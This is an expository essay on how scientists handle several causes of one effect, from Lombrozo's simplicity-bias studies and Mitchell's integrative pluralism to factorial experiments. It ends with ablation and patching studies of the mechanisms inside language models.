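Participants in the urn game could see which balls John had drawn, but doctors and investigators often have to work out which causes were present, and a preference for one cause can then lead to error. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the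 most satisfying explanation.

That choice can be rational. If the diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, using eight sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two occur independently, about 610 × 620/750 = 504 aliens have both, so the pair is about ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39 per cent of participants chose the single disease, and 67 per cent did when the pair was only twice as likely.

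Lombrozo estimated that participants as a group weighted the numbers about correctly, but started out treating the single disease as about four times as likely as the pair. On this estimate, the numbers would have to make the pair about four times as likely before half of them chose it. In a separate question, 69 per cent of participants correctly calculated a joint probability, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

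In a third experiment, 108 participants saw individual aliens with and without each disease instead of totals. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, those who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent. The true figure was about 7 per cent. Lombrozo argued that the choice had distorted the estimates, rather than the reverse, because the two groups' estimates didn't differ when the numbers were more favourable to the single disease.

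The preference for a single disease was much weaker when participants didn't have to work out the joint probability. In a version where the pair was one and a half times as likely, 61 per cent chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17 per cent chose it. When Lombrozo asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving that figure, 46 per cent chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61 per cent.

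How much people prefer one cause over two depends on how the causes relate to the effects. In a study of 544 adults, Liquin and Lombrozo found that the preference was strongest when one cause could explain two independent effects in place of two separate causes. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that were together enough to produce one effect, and it reversed when each of the two was enough alone.

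### Bias or useful pointer

Lombrozo's results support Chamberlin's complaint that people are satisfied once they have found a cause. But those results concern people deciding what happened, and they don't show that naming the match is a mistake when we already know about the oxygen.

Woodward argues that when people select one of several known causes, they often pick the best one to change. Someone who wants a fire should bring a match, because the dry leaves are probably there already. If either of two diseases is enough to kill, a health service that wants to prevent deaths should usually start with the more common one. This would explain why people choose the unusual cause when an effect needs both causes, and the usual one when either is enough.

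Some evidence also suggests that selection need not distort people's judgements about whether something was a cause at all. Woodward cites unpublished experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues on collisions in which one object produces the effect before another can. Participants rated the first object highest and the second zero, however often each usually struck. Abnormality seems to affect which cause people emphasise, but in these cases it did not make them count the second object as a cause.

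Abnormality is an unreliable guide to action, though. Lightning is rare, for example, but nobody can easily prevent it. Woodward's best example is a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. If many different infections could have killed the patient, each is less common than malnutrition. The formula therefore selects the infection as the cause, and Woodward expects a death certificate would too. But preventing that one infection would leave the patient exposed to the others, while better nutrition would protect against many of them.

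## When explanations compete and when they are parts of one account

When a malnourished patient dies of an infection, a doctor may blame the infection and a health official may blame malnutrition. They may agree about everything that happened and be interested in different parts of it. In other cases, people who name different causes disagree about what happened, and at least one of them is wrong. Scientists who mistake compatible explanations for rivals can waste years trying to refute something true. If they accept both of two conflicting explanations, they may never find out which one is false.

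Two explanations compete only if they answer the same question about the same effect and either contradict each other or give the causes incompatible weights. *The levels of analysis revisited* (MacDougall-Shackleton, 2011) gives an example of two explanations that answer different questions. Male birds sing in spring to attract mates, and they also sing because their testosterone has risen. The first explains what singing achieves and the second explains what triggers it, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Both could still be false, so each needs its own evidence.

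If two explanations answer the same question, we can check whether they contradict each other. They do if one says that a single cause was solely responsible and the other says that another cause contributed. The weights they give to causes conflict only if they measure the same thing. In the lung cancer data, the 85% for smoking and the 79% for asbestos are compatible, because each measures the effect of removing a different cause. But if one researcher put smoking's figure at 85% and another put it at 40% for the same workers, they would disagree.

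*Explanation in biology* argues that scientists' explanatory aims determine whether their explanations compete or complement each other. Aims do determine which question a scientist asks. But if two people give contradictory answers to the same question, both answers can't be true, whatever their aims.

### Levels of analysis

Biologists have a well-known way of sorting questions. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished "how" questions, about causes within an organism's lifetime, from "why" questions, about its evolution. Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions, and in 1988 Paul Sherman presented these as four levels of analysis. For the division of labour in a honeybee colony, they are:

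| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| **Evolutionary origins** | Why did division of labour arise when it did among the bees' ancestors? |
| **Functional consequences** | How does it help a colony now? |
| **Development** | How does a worker's behaviour change over its life? |
| **Mechanisms** | Which hormones and signals lead a worker to start a task? |

Sherman added the rule that "competition between alternatives appropriately occurs within and not among levels". The rule prevents some pointless arguments, such as one over which of the two explanations of birdsong is correct. But the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003), objected that the scheme is wrong about which explanations conflict and which are compatible.

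Explanations at the same level can be compatible, because each may describe one of several causes. MacDougall-Shackleton gives an example from songbird research. When a bird hears certain songs, a gene called ZENK becomes more active in brain regions that process sound. One hypothesis is that these regions store memories of songs, which is supported by the finding that the response in zebra finches is related to how accurately a bird learned its song. Another is that the response reflects attention, which is supported by the finding that moving the loudspeaker increases the response to the same song. Both hypotheses are about mechanisms, but both could be true, because the same regions could store memories and also respond more when a bird pays attention.

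Explanations at different levels can also conflict. Suppose a biologist says that division of labour helps a colony because workers who stick to one task get better at it. This explanation of function assumes that workers stick to one task. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, argued that there is little evidence of such lasting specialization, and that the way colonies allocate tasks has other advantages, such as resilience. If Gordon is right, a finding about what individual workers do undermines an explanation of what division of labour is for.

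In *Why integrative pluralism?*, Mitchell warned that Sherman's rule can encourage isolation, because scientists may conclude that if answers at different levels never compete, they can ignore work at other levels. But processes at one level often affect those at another. For example, the genes in a population limit the variation that natural selection can act on, and selection then changes which genes are common. Someone who studied only one of these processes would not understand it.

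### Division of labour in social insects

Mitchell's main example is the division of labour in honeybee colonies. Younger workers usually do jobs inside the nest, such as cleaning and tending the brood, and older ones forage. Some specialize more than others, and workers switch jobs as the colony's needs change. Biologists have explained this by genetic differences between workers, by learning and by self-organization, in which order arises without an overall plan from how individuals respond to their surroundings and to one another. *Self-organization and the evolution of division of labor* (Page and Mitchell, 1998) showed how self-organization could produce the main features of division of labour.

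A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a colony has 100 workers and its need for food grows by 30 units every night. A worker forages on any day when the need has reached that worker's threshold, and brings back one unit. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 100, the need is 30 every morning and the same 30 workers go out each day. If a predator eats all 30, the need rises to 60 and the 30 workers with the next-lowest thresholds take over. But if every worker had a threshold of 50, the whole colony would go out every second day and nobody would specialize.

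This model assumes the differences in threshold without explaining them. A genetic model can explain why workers differ in the first place, and a learning model can explain how they come to differ, if finding food makes a worker readier to forage again. Each model is an idealization that describes what one cause would do if nothing else interfered. Mitchell argues that such models don't contradict one another, because omitting a cause from a model implies nothing about what that cause does.

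In a real colony, however, the causes act together. If all the workers began with the same threshold and experience, they would start foraging together and learn equally, so learning would not produce any specialists. If genetic differences led some workers to start slightly earlier, those workers would learn first, and the gap between them and the rest would widen. Because genes and learning would interact, nobody could explain the colony by adding up the results of two separate models.

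The right combination also varies between species. Ants divide their labour much as bees do, but Mitchell points out that ant colonies generally have much less genetic diversity than honeybee colonies. A self-organization model in which genes supply the differences would therefore often fail for ants. However, biologists have found one ant species with nearly as much genetic diversity as honeybees.

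Mitchell thinks there is only one true integrated explanation for honeybees and one, possibly different, for leaf-cutting ants. So explanations do compete when scientists apply them to a particular case. If one biologist says that genetic differences account for all the specialization in a colony and another says that learning contributed, they can't both be right, even though the genetic model and the learning model are compatible.

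### Integrative pluralism

Mitchell argues that scientists need many models of different causes and levels of organization, and that they should integrate these models when they explain a particular phenomenon. She calls this view integrative pluralism and presents it as an alternative both to isolation and to reductionism, the view that explanations of complex things should ultimately follow from a theory of their simplest parts.

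She describes three ways to integrate models. The simplest is a mechanical rule, such as adding forces as vectors, which works when causes are independent and their effects add up. Scientists can also build one model of several causes within a limited field, which she calls local theoretical unification. For example, ecologists had evidence for two separate theories of food webs, one about the influence of predators and the other about the supply of nutrients, so some proposed a model that included both.

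The third way, explanatory concrete integration, is to assemble an explanation for a single case. Mitchell's example is a project to model the fish of Lake Erie as zebra mussels invaded, phosphorus levels fell, toxic contamination continued and people fished. The model includes eleven groups of fish that eat plankton and six that eat other fish, along with the plankton, the mussels and several chemicals.

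It also has to represent differences between parts of the lake, because plankton do not respond to light and nutrients in simple proportion. Suppose an alga grows only where the light level is above 6. If the level is 8 in half of the lake and 2 in the other half, the alga will grow in the brighter half. A model that used the average level of 5 would predict that the alga grows nowhere.

Mitchell doubts that there could be a general method for this kind of integration. In complex systems, causes act at different scales and speeds, and they combine differently from case to case. A method that works for Lake Erie might also work for some similar lakes, but she sees no reason to expect it to work everywhere. Her view is hard to test as a whole because it doesn't specify in advance how the models for a new case should fit together, but it implies that any successful combination will need evidence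 about the case itself.

### Whether integration is always possible or useful

Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?*, agree that integration is often essential, but argue that a system's complexity does not guarantee that scientists can integrate their explanations of it, or that they should. One of their examples is research on stem cells, which can renew themselves or turn into other kinds of cell. Most researchers do experiments to find the molecules responsible. A smaller group looks for general principles that govern how a cell's state changes, using abstract mathematical networks that represent the state as a pattern of gene activity. Experimenters complain that these networks don't correspond to any real ones, while modellers object that the experiments reveal no general principles. Deulofeu and Suárez conclude that the two groups cannot integrate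 their approaches as long as each keeps its own standard of explanation.

These two kinds of explanation need not compete, though, by the test of rivalry. A group can refuse to count something as a good explanation without contradicting any of the explanation's claims. The groups would disagree about the facts if a model predicted that a certain change in gene activity would stop cells from renewing themselves and an experiment found that it did not. The example of these groups shows that scientists may not want to integrate their work, but it doesn't show that their explanations are incompatible.

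Deulofeu and Suárez raise a better objection with their example of bone fracture. At an intermediate scale, bone has a dense outer layer and a spongy network inside, and differences in this structure help explain why some people's bones break more easily. At a much smaller scale, bone consists of sheets of crystals, collagen and water. Models at that scale give the same density for young people, old people and people with osteoporosis, so they can't explain why an old person's bone broke when a young person's did not. Adding the smaller scale would make the explanation longer without improving it. Deulofeu and Suárez expect Mitchell to reply that her view is pragmatic and doesn't require integration that serves no purpose. That seems a fair reply, but it means that a system's complexity doesn't determine how much an explanation of it should include.

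Deulofeu and Suárez's most ambitious argument is about networks such as ecosystems and the World Wide Web, which can have the same mathematical structure although they consist of completely different things. They infer that in some such systems only the structure of the whole causes the system's behaviour, while the parts just make up the system. They admit that this argument needs more development. It also has a serious gap, because the fact that other parts could have produced the same behaviour doesn't show that the actual parts played no causal role.

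In *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, Mitchell (2023) restates her position and says more about when integration is needed. If the features that one model leaves out are causally independent of the rest, or fit neatly inside them, scientists may be able to simply combine the models, producing "islands of local unification". Otherwise they have to work out how each model should change in light of the others.

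Mitchell illustrates this with two methods of finding a protein's structure: X-ray crystallography, which uses proteins in crystals, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses proteins in solution. A comparison of 109 nearly identical proteins found that the two methods gave surprisingly different structures. In "joint refinement", scientists first correct for the known biases of each method. Each method then leaves a set of possible structures, and scientists keep only those in both sets. If X-ray crystallography left structures 1 to 6 and NMR left 4 to 9, only 4, 5 and 6 would remain, so using both methods would rule out more structures than using either one alone. If the sets did not overlap, the results would be incompatible and at least one would be wrong. Mitchell's own method therefore allows for integration to fail and lets scientists detect when it has.

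### One complete account or many

A monist can accept that scientists use many models and still think that one complete account would contain everything true in them. Mitchell finds the argument for reductionism, the best-known form of monism, compelling at first sight. Reductionists argue that there is only one world and everything in it is made of matter, so every true explanation of larger things should follow from a full description of the world's smallest parts and their interactions. Railton's ideal explanatory text is a similar ideal for explaining single events.

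Mitchell accepts that there is one material world but denies that this implies one complete theory of it. Every useful representation leaves something out, and what it leaves out varies. To describe how a protein folds, physicists may treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but leave out the other molecules in a cell. Biologists include those molecules because some of them help proteins fold. None of these models can be translated into another without losing something. A representation that left nothing out would be more like a duplicate of the protein, and little more useful to scientists than the protein itself.

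This is a good reason not to demand a complete account, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. A monist could reply that the complete account is an ideal and doesn't have to be convenient. The philosopher John Dupré argued more radically that because reduction fails, physical causes can't be enough to determine everything that happens. Mitchell objects that the failures Dupré cites show only that nobody has achieved reduction in those cases, and that it might still be possible in principle. She holds that every event may have a complete physical cause even if no single physical theory can represent all of it.

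Van der Merwe (2023), in *How pluralistic is pluralism really?*, questions how far Mitchell's view differs from monism. Van der Merwe suggests adopting pluralism as a short-term strategy while pursuing unity in the long term, and thinks that views like Mitchell's already tacitly aim at unified understanding. This seems close to Mitchell's own position on particular cases, since she expects one true integrated explanation of division of labour in honeybees and requires that accounts of the same world not contradict one another. The remaining disagreement is about general theories. A monist expects the explanations for bees, ants and lakes to converge eventually on a few principles, whereas Mitchell expects that they mostly won't.

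### What happens when a causal claim fails

Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that a claim is right or wrong only by the standards of some group. Suppose a biologist says that the workers in an ant colony specialize because of their genetic differences, but a test shows that they have none. A pluralist should say that the explanation is false of this colony, even if the same genetic model is correct for honeybees. A relativist could say that it is false by the standards of those who ran the test but acceptable to a group with other standards. Mitchell also rejects the slogan "anything goes", which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used for the view that no method in science is privileged. She thinks that some explanations are better than others and that scientists should not keep every proposed theory.

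However, it isn't always clear what has failed. To find out what a gene does, biologists often disable it and compare the resulting animals with normal ones. Mitchell reports that in roughly 30 per cent of the experiments where the animals survive, they show little or no visible difference. Mario Capecchi, who invented the technique, suspected mistakes in the experiments. Others concluded that the gene did not cause the trait being studied. The biologist Ralph Greenspan proposed that the other genes reorganize when one is missing and produce the trait by a different route, so the disabled gene may well be a cause in normal animals.

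Pluralism doesn't make all three answers acceptable for the same gene. If the experiment was faulty, a better one should find a difference. If the other genes reorganized, their activity should have changed. If someone proposed reorganization whenever an experiment found no effect, but never checked for such changes, the claim about the gene would be impossible to refute.

Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, argues that some pluralists have not separated their views from relativism. The philosophers Helen Longino and Hasok Chang both judge scientific success within communities or systems of practice, and they add broader values for judging the communities or systems themselves. Ross objects that each community will interpret those broader values by its own standards, so it has no independent way to tell whether another community's approach conflicts with its own or is merely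 different. This objection has less force against Mitchell, who requires explanations of the same world to be consistent no matter who proposes them.

Ross thinks scientists should treat different approaches as conflicting until someone shows that they are compatible. The evidence Ross uses is the evolutionary synthesis of about 1920 to 1950, when biologists combined genetics with the theory of natural selection. R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright argued for years over what drives adaptation. Fisher attributed it mostly to selection in large populations, while Wright gave random genetic drift in small populations a larger role. Both accepted that selection and drift occur, so they mainly disagreed about how much each mattered. Ross argues that such friction leads scientists to improve their own ideas and examine their rivals'. In Ross's view, science succeeds through this friction and a shared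 aim of finding the truth, not through the number of approaches.

One historical episode can't establish how science succeeds in general, and presuming that explanations conflict may encourage the fallacy of the single cause. But Ross's presumption would at least make the two groups of stem cell researchers ask whether the modellers' predictions agree with the experimenters' results. Under Sherman's rule, nobody would have asked whether worker insects specialize long enough to get better at their tasks, because that question connects two levels.

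## Testing causes that may all be at work

Scientists often design tests to pick one of several explanations, even when more than one could be true. Such tests can lead them to reject a real cause, but if they stop trying to eliminate hypotheses, they may keep proposed causes that had no effect.

### Keeping hypotheses or eliminating them

Chamberlin proposed the method of multiple working hypotheses partly to keep people from becoming attached to one explanation. He thought that people love their own explanations as parents love their children. They notice the facts that fit and neglect those that don't, until the explanation becomes a "ruling theory". Treating the explanation as a working hypothesis, used only to guide investigation, was an improvement, but people could become attached to that too. Someone who develops every reasonable hypothesis from the start is less likely to have a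 favourite. Each hypothesis also suggests its own tests, which makes the investigation more thorough.

There is some evidence for the attachment he described. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* (Betini, Avgar and Fryxell, 2017) describes a study in which Ian Mitroff repeatedly interviewed 42 NASA scientists during the Apollo missions. The scientists whom colleagues considered most attached to their theories about the moon did not change their views, even when the missions brought back overwhelming evidence against those views.

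Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, credited Chamberlin with solving this problem, but proposed a method with a different goal. In his method, scientists list alternative hypotheses, design an experiment in which each possible result would exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat the process with refined versions of the hypotheses that remain. For example, chemists wanted to know whether the bonds in a benzene ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. Alternating bonds would give five forms of benzene with two substituents, and equivalent bonds would give three. There are three, which rules out alternating bonds.

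This works because the bonds can't both alternate and be equivalent. Platt wrote as if all hypotheses ruled each other out in this way. If two scientists have different hypotheses, he thought, "one of them must be eliminated". Chamberlin expected several to survive, because several causes are often involved. Even one of Platt's own examples left two possibilities. Biologists asked whether DNA always has two strands or can have three, and an experiment showed that it can have either, depending on the surrounding ion concentration.

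Suppose biologists know that predators, disease or both reduced a population of fish. If they show that predators had no effect, disease must have been responsible. But if they show that predators did have an effect, disease may or may not have contributed too. So they can reject a hypothesis that fails its own test, but not just because another hypothesis passed.

The biologists could make the hypotheses exclusive by restating them as "only predators", "only disease" and "both". Only one of these can be true, so Platt's method applies again. However, the list grows quickly. Three possible causes can combine in seven ways and ten in 1,023, not counting the case in which none acted. Even if the biologists found the right combination, they would not know how much each cause mattered, which Chamberlin also wanted to know.

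In 1983 James Quinn and Arthur Dunham argued against applying this kind of hypothesis testing rigidly in ecology, where predators, disease, competition and weather may all affect one population. Elner and Vadas (1990), in *Inference in Ecology*, called Quinn and Dunham's arguments convincing but thought ecologists had gone too far the other way. Their example was research on sea urchins off Nova Scotia. In the early 1970s the urchins multiplied and ate the kelp beds bare while lobster catches fell, and biologists proposed that lobsters had been limiting the number of urchins.

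Elner and Vadas reviewed 23 papers and an abstract on the subject, published up to 1985. Together, these invoked 31 components of the system, such as crabs, water temperature and the urchins' habit of gathering in groups, and as many as 18 at once. Only eight of the papers took an experimental approach. The researchers under review had changed their overall account three times, but not because experiments had refuted it. For instance, they gave up the idea of a three- to four-year cycle when the bare areas lasted longer than that. Some also set aside results that didn't fit, such as the finding that lobsters prefer crabs to urchins.

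This is a fair warning against accepting many causes without testing any of them. Elner and Vadas concluded that the evidence gave no reason to reject the hypothesis that predators have no effect, but they did not rule out an effect. That caution matters because an experiment can easily miss a real cause.

### Three ways to miss a real cause

In 1982 the ecologists Ray Hilborn and Stephen Stearns described three ways people can wrongly reject a real cause when they assume that an effect has only one.

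Variation from other causes may hide the effect of the one being tested. Suppose extra water makes plants 10 cm taller on average, but differences in soil, shade and pests make heights vary with a standard deviation of 30 cm. An experiment with ten watered and ten unwatered plants would fail to find a statistically significant effect about nine times in ten. If uniform conditions reduced the standard deviation to 5 cm, the same experiment would almost always find one.

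The cause may also work only in combination with another. Someone who drops lit matches in a wet forest could conclude that matches don't cause forest fires. Dropping more matches would not correct this mistake, because a fire also needs dry leaves.

Finally, several causes may each be enough to produce the effect. If someone turns off the sprinkler on a rainy night and the lawn still gets wet, it would be wrong to infer that sprinklers don't wet lawns. Biologists who disable a gene face the same problem.

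Hilborn and Stearns thought that such mistakes had held back several areas of ecology and evolutionary biology. They also gave a medical example, atherosclerosis, in which fatty deposits build up in the walls of arteries. Researchers had studied blood fats, smoking, diabetes, the immune system and the mechanics of blood flow as possible influences. Hilborn and Stearns believed that studies of single factors had significantly delayed the discovery that several were involved. The length of any delay is hard to know, but all three mistakes were possible. For example, a study of smoking could miss its effect if participants differed greatly in their blood fats.

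### Testing several causes together

Hilborn and Stearns proposed three remedies: factorial experiments, models that predict quantities over time, and response surfaces. In *Developing multiple hypotheses in behavioural ecology*, Dochtermann and Jenkins (2011) later recommended the same methods for complex problems.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the causes. For water and fertiliser, this means growing plants with neither, with each alone and with both, as in the earlier two-cause table. If there are ten plants in each group, all 40 help to measure both the effect of water and the effect of fertiliser. The experiment also shows whether the two interact, and whether either is enough by itself.

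The drawback is the size of the experiment. Betini and colleagues give the example of Henry Wilbur, who used 64 tanks to study how pairs of pond species affect larger communities. He started every species at the same density, although density could have affected the results. To test three densities of each of four species, he would have needed 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, or 324 tanks at four per combination.

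Experimenters can save money by testing only some of the combinations, but then they have to assume that certain interactions don't exist. Suppose an outcome is 10 when both B and C are present and 0 otherwise, while A does nothing. An experimenter tests half of the eight possible combinations, which are A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The results are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The average outcome is 5 with A and 0 without it, and the same is true of B and C. A appears to matter as much as B and C because this design can't distinguish an effect of A from an interaction between B and C.

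Quantitative models help when the possible causes all push in the same direction. Suppose a lake starts with 1,000 fish, and separate measurements suggest that predators would remove 10 per cent of them each year and fishing 20 per cent. Either would make the number fall, so we can't tell from a fall alone which was at work. But after three years, the lake should have 729 fish if only predators acted, 512 if only fishing did, and 373 if both did. A count of the fish could therefore refute the explanation that both were at work.

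Platt's advice suits some problems better than others. He thought most of the great issues in science were qualitative, and that disproof was strongest when it needed no measurement. That is true of the benzene ring, where scientists only have to count the compounds. For the fish, every hypothesis makes the same qualitative prediction, so only numerical predictions can distinguish them. Those predictions are only as accurate as the measured rates. If predators actually removed 28 per cent of the fish each year, predation alone would leave 373.

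A response surface shows how the outcome changes across many levels of each cause. For water and fertiliser, an experimenter might fit this equation to the results:

height = a + bW + cF + dW² + eF² + fWF

W and F are the amounts of water and fertiliser, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data. The squared terms allow a cause to help up to a point and then do harm, and the last term allows the two causes to interact. An experiment that tests only two amounts of a cause can miss this rise and fall. If a plant grows to 30 cm with 0 litres of extra water, 50 cm with 10 litres and 30 cm with 20 litres, someone who compared only 0 and 20 litres would conclude that water makes no difference.

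Ecologists also use statistical models to estimate several effects at once, such as those of bark, wood density and fire on tree deaths. Bolker recommends deciding on principled grounds, before the analysis, which causes to include, and keeping them all in the model. Researchers then assume that several causes may be at work and estimate how strong each one is. Bolker sees this approach as complementing strong inference, not replacing it. None of these methods can find a cause that nobody thought to include, so scientists still need Chamberlin's advice to consider every reasonable hypothesis.

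### When evidence for one cause counts against another

Finding one cause can change how likely another is, even if nobody has tested for the second one. In the earlier wet-lawn example, learning that the sprinkler ran lowered the probability of rain from about 53 per cent to 10 per cent. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away". It does not happen if the effect needs both causes.

Many real cases fall between these two. If A and B occur independently, learning that B was present makes A less likely when

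p(both) × p(neither) < p(A alone) × p(B alone)

where each p is the probability of the effect under that condition. For the lawn, the left side is 1 × 0 and the right side is 1 × 1, so learning about the sprinkler makes rain less likely. If the left side is larger, learning about B makes A more likely. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of people with neither of two risk factors, 2 per cent of those with one and 50 per cent of those with both, and each factor is present in a tenth of the population. A patient with the disease has about a 41 per cent chance of having factor A. If we learn that the patient has factor B, the chance rises to about 74 per cent.

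When the two sides are equal, learning about B doesn't change how likely A is. The earlier hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer among smokers and drinkers are an example, since 12 × 1 = 4 × 3. If smoking and drinking are independent in the population, learning that a patient drank would be no reason to doubt that the patient also smoked. So before scientists treat the discovery of one cause as evidence against another, they need to know how the two combine. They could often avoid the problem by looking for the second cause directly, for instance by checking a rain gauge.

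### How often scientists test more than one hypothesis

To find out how often biologists follow Chamberlin's and Platt's advice, Betini and colleagues examined 100 papers published between 2001 and 2011, 20 from each of five leading journals in ecology and evolution. They report in their abstract that only 21 studies tested more than one hypothesis and only eight tested more than two. Their detailed breakdown adds up to 22, with 14 studies that tested two hypotheses and eight that tested more. Another 27 studies had no research hypothesis.

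Betini and colleagues blame this partly on biases, such as the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe, and partly on practical obstacles, including the cost of large experiments and the difficulty of publishing complicated results. They treat Chamberlin's method and Platt's as one approach, but their figures may be a reason to separate the two. Only four of the 22 studies tested mutually exclusive hypotheses. In the other 18, more than one hypothesis could have been true, so support for one would not have eliminated the rest.

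### Arguing about relative importance

When several causes turn out to be real, scientists often argue about which matters most. The philosopher John Beatty (1997) explained in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?* why this happens so often in biology. Evolution has few if any laws of its own, and different lineages have different histories, so biologists often have good evidence for several theories about the same subject and argue about how much each one explains.

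Beatty doubted that such arguments were worth having. If biologists believed that one process explained 55 per cent of cases and another 45 per cent, and then discovered that the figures were reversed, he would see little of interest in the discovery. The percentages are accidents of evolutionary history, and further evolution could change them.

Deaven replied in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology* that these disputes take three forms, which people often confuse. In a dispute about frequency, each case has one cause, and biologists ask how many cases each cause explains. The standard example is the origin of new species. In allopatric speciation, a barrier such as a mountain range divides a population, and the two parts evolve separately. In sympatric speciation, a new species arises without such a barrier. Their relative frequency depends on which species biologists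 count. Allopatric speciation is much more common across all living things, but sympatric speciation is far more common than usual among fish in lakes with many closely related species.

In a dispute about efficacy, several causes act in the same case, and biologists ask which made the biggest difference. For example, male prairie dogs may leave their colony to avoid breeding with relatives, and the food supply may also affect whether they go. Suppose the chance of leaving is 80 per cent when a male has many relatives nearby and food is plentiful, 30 per cent if we take away the relatives, and 60 per cent if we instead make food scarce. Removing the relatives lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, and making food scarce lowers it by 20. This ranks the two causes without dividing the effect between them. The ranking depends on how big a change in each cause we consider, and a more severe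 food shortage might have made a bigger difference than removing the relatives.

Deaven calls the third form a blended dispute. Several causes act in each of many cases, and biologists ask how often each one is the strongest. Suppose cause A makes a difference of 6 points and cause B a difference of 5 in each of eight populations, while in each of two others A makes a difference of 5 and B of 40. A is stronger in most populations, but B has the larger average effect (12 points against 5.8), so two biologists could name different causes as "more important" and both be right.

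Scientists can also mistake one form of question for another. In 1984 Jim Moore and Rauf Ali argued that competition was the major cause of young mammals leaving home, and that inbreeding avoidance wasn't needed to explain it. F. Stephen Dobson and William Jones replied a year later that the two explanations were compatible, because both causes could affect the same species. In Deaven's terms, Moore and Ali treated the question as about frequency, when it was at least partly about efficacy.

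Deaven also answered Beatty's doubts directly. If biologists know how often each cause has been responsible in the past, they have a starting estimate for the next case. How much this helps depends on the figures. Suppose the evidence in a new case favours the second of two causes by two to one. If the first cause explains 90 per cent of cases in general, it is still more likely here, with a probability of 82 per cent. If it explains only 10 per cent, its probability is about 5 per cent. But if the general figure changes from 55 to 45 per cent, its probability only falls from 38 to 29 per cent. Deaven is right that even this is worth something, though the difference does seem to matter little in Beatty's example.

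Disputes about how often a cause operates can also lead to discoveries about how causes work. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura found that genes had changed too fast for natural selection alone to explain, and proposed that most of the changes were neutral and had spread by random drift. Biologists argued about what proportion were neutral. When some evidence didn't fit Kimura's predictions, Tomoko Ohta suggested that many changes were slightly harmful or slightly helpful, so that both selection and drift affected them. Biologists then had to ask how often drift was stronger than selection, which depended partly on population size.

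### What these disputes teach and what they cost

In 2021 the philosopher Karen Kovaka argued that disputes about frequency are valuable even if nobody settles them, because they lead scientists to find out under what conditions each cause can act. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, added that as scientists learn more about what could have produced an effect, they may become less able to say what did produce it in a particular case.

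Their main example is again the origin of species. By 1963 most biologists agreed with Ernst Mayr that new animal species almost always arise through geographical separation. Models published in the 1960s showed that a species could also split without separation, but only under narrow conditions. Models from the 1980s showed that these conditions were less restrictive than people had thought. Biologists now understood speciation better, but they no longer had good grounds for attributing a particular species' origin to separation if their only reason had been that there seemed to be no realistic alternative.

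The explanation may have been true all along. Kovaka and Novick take knowledge to require both truth and adequate grounds, so they describe the change as a real loss of knowledge. A reviewer objected that the biologist never had adequate grounds and had just neglected other possible causes. Kovaka and Novick replied that it is reasonable to ignore a cause when the best available evidence suggests it couldn't have produced the effect. On their view, the standards for good evidence changed when the new models appeared.

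Whichever description is right, the new models undermined only some of the biologists' claims. Kovaka and Novick distinguish between claiming that a cause exists, that it can produce an effect, and that it did so in a given case. The discovery that species can split without separation casts doubt on claims that separation split particular species, but not on the claim that separation can split species. Biologists can restore the claims about particular species only with evidence about those species, such as where their ancestors lived.

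## Several mechanisms behind one answer from a language model

Researchers who want to explain a language model's answer can run the model again on the same text, change any of the numbers inside it and see how this affects the answer. These experiments have shown that several mechanisms can contribute to a single answer, and that disabling a mechanism can be a poor way to find out what it contributed.

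### Looking inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, processes the information at each token. Heads and MLPs add their output to a token's list instead of replacing the list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as high.

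Researchers can test what a component does by disabling it, for example by setting its output to zero. This is called ablation. They can also use patching, which replaces the model's internal activity on one text with its activity on another. Patching in activity from an unrelated text is a common way to ablate a component.

Because components add their outputs, researchers can also calculate how much each one adds directly to a token's score. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this direct effect, which is a contribution, from the total effect of an ablation, which is the difference made, including any changes in later components. Direct effects are amounts of the same thing and add up to the score, apart from a final step that rescales the total. A token's score can therefore be divided among components much as a wall can be divided between two bricklayers.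 This division doesn't fully explain the score, because a component may matter mainly by supplying information to later ones.

### Three ways to find an answer in a list

Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use three mechanisms for questions of this sort:

- **Positional:** the model finds that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the name from the second clause.
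- **Lexical:** the model uses the word "pie" itself to retrieve the name that goes with it.
- **Reflexive:** the model uses a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". It stored this pointer at "pie" when it read the clause, and the question brings it back.

The reflexive mechanism, which seems roundabout, is useful because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model can't go back and record at "Ann" that she loves pie, but it can store a pointer to "Ann" at "pie". If the question is "What does Ann love?", the answer comes after the name, so the lexical mechanism can work.

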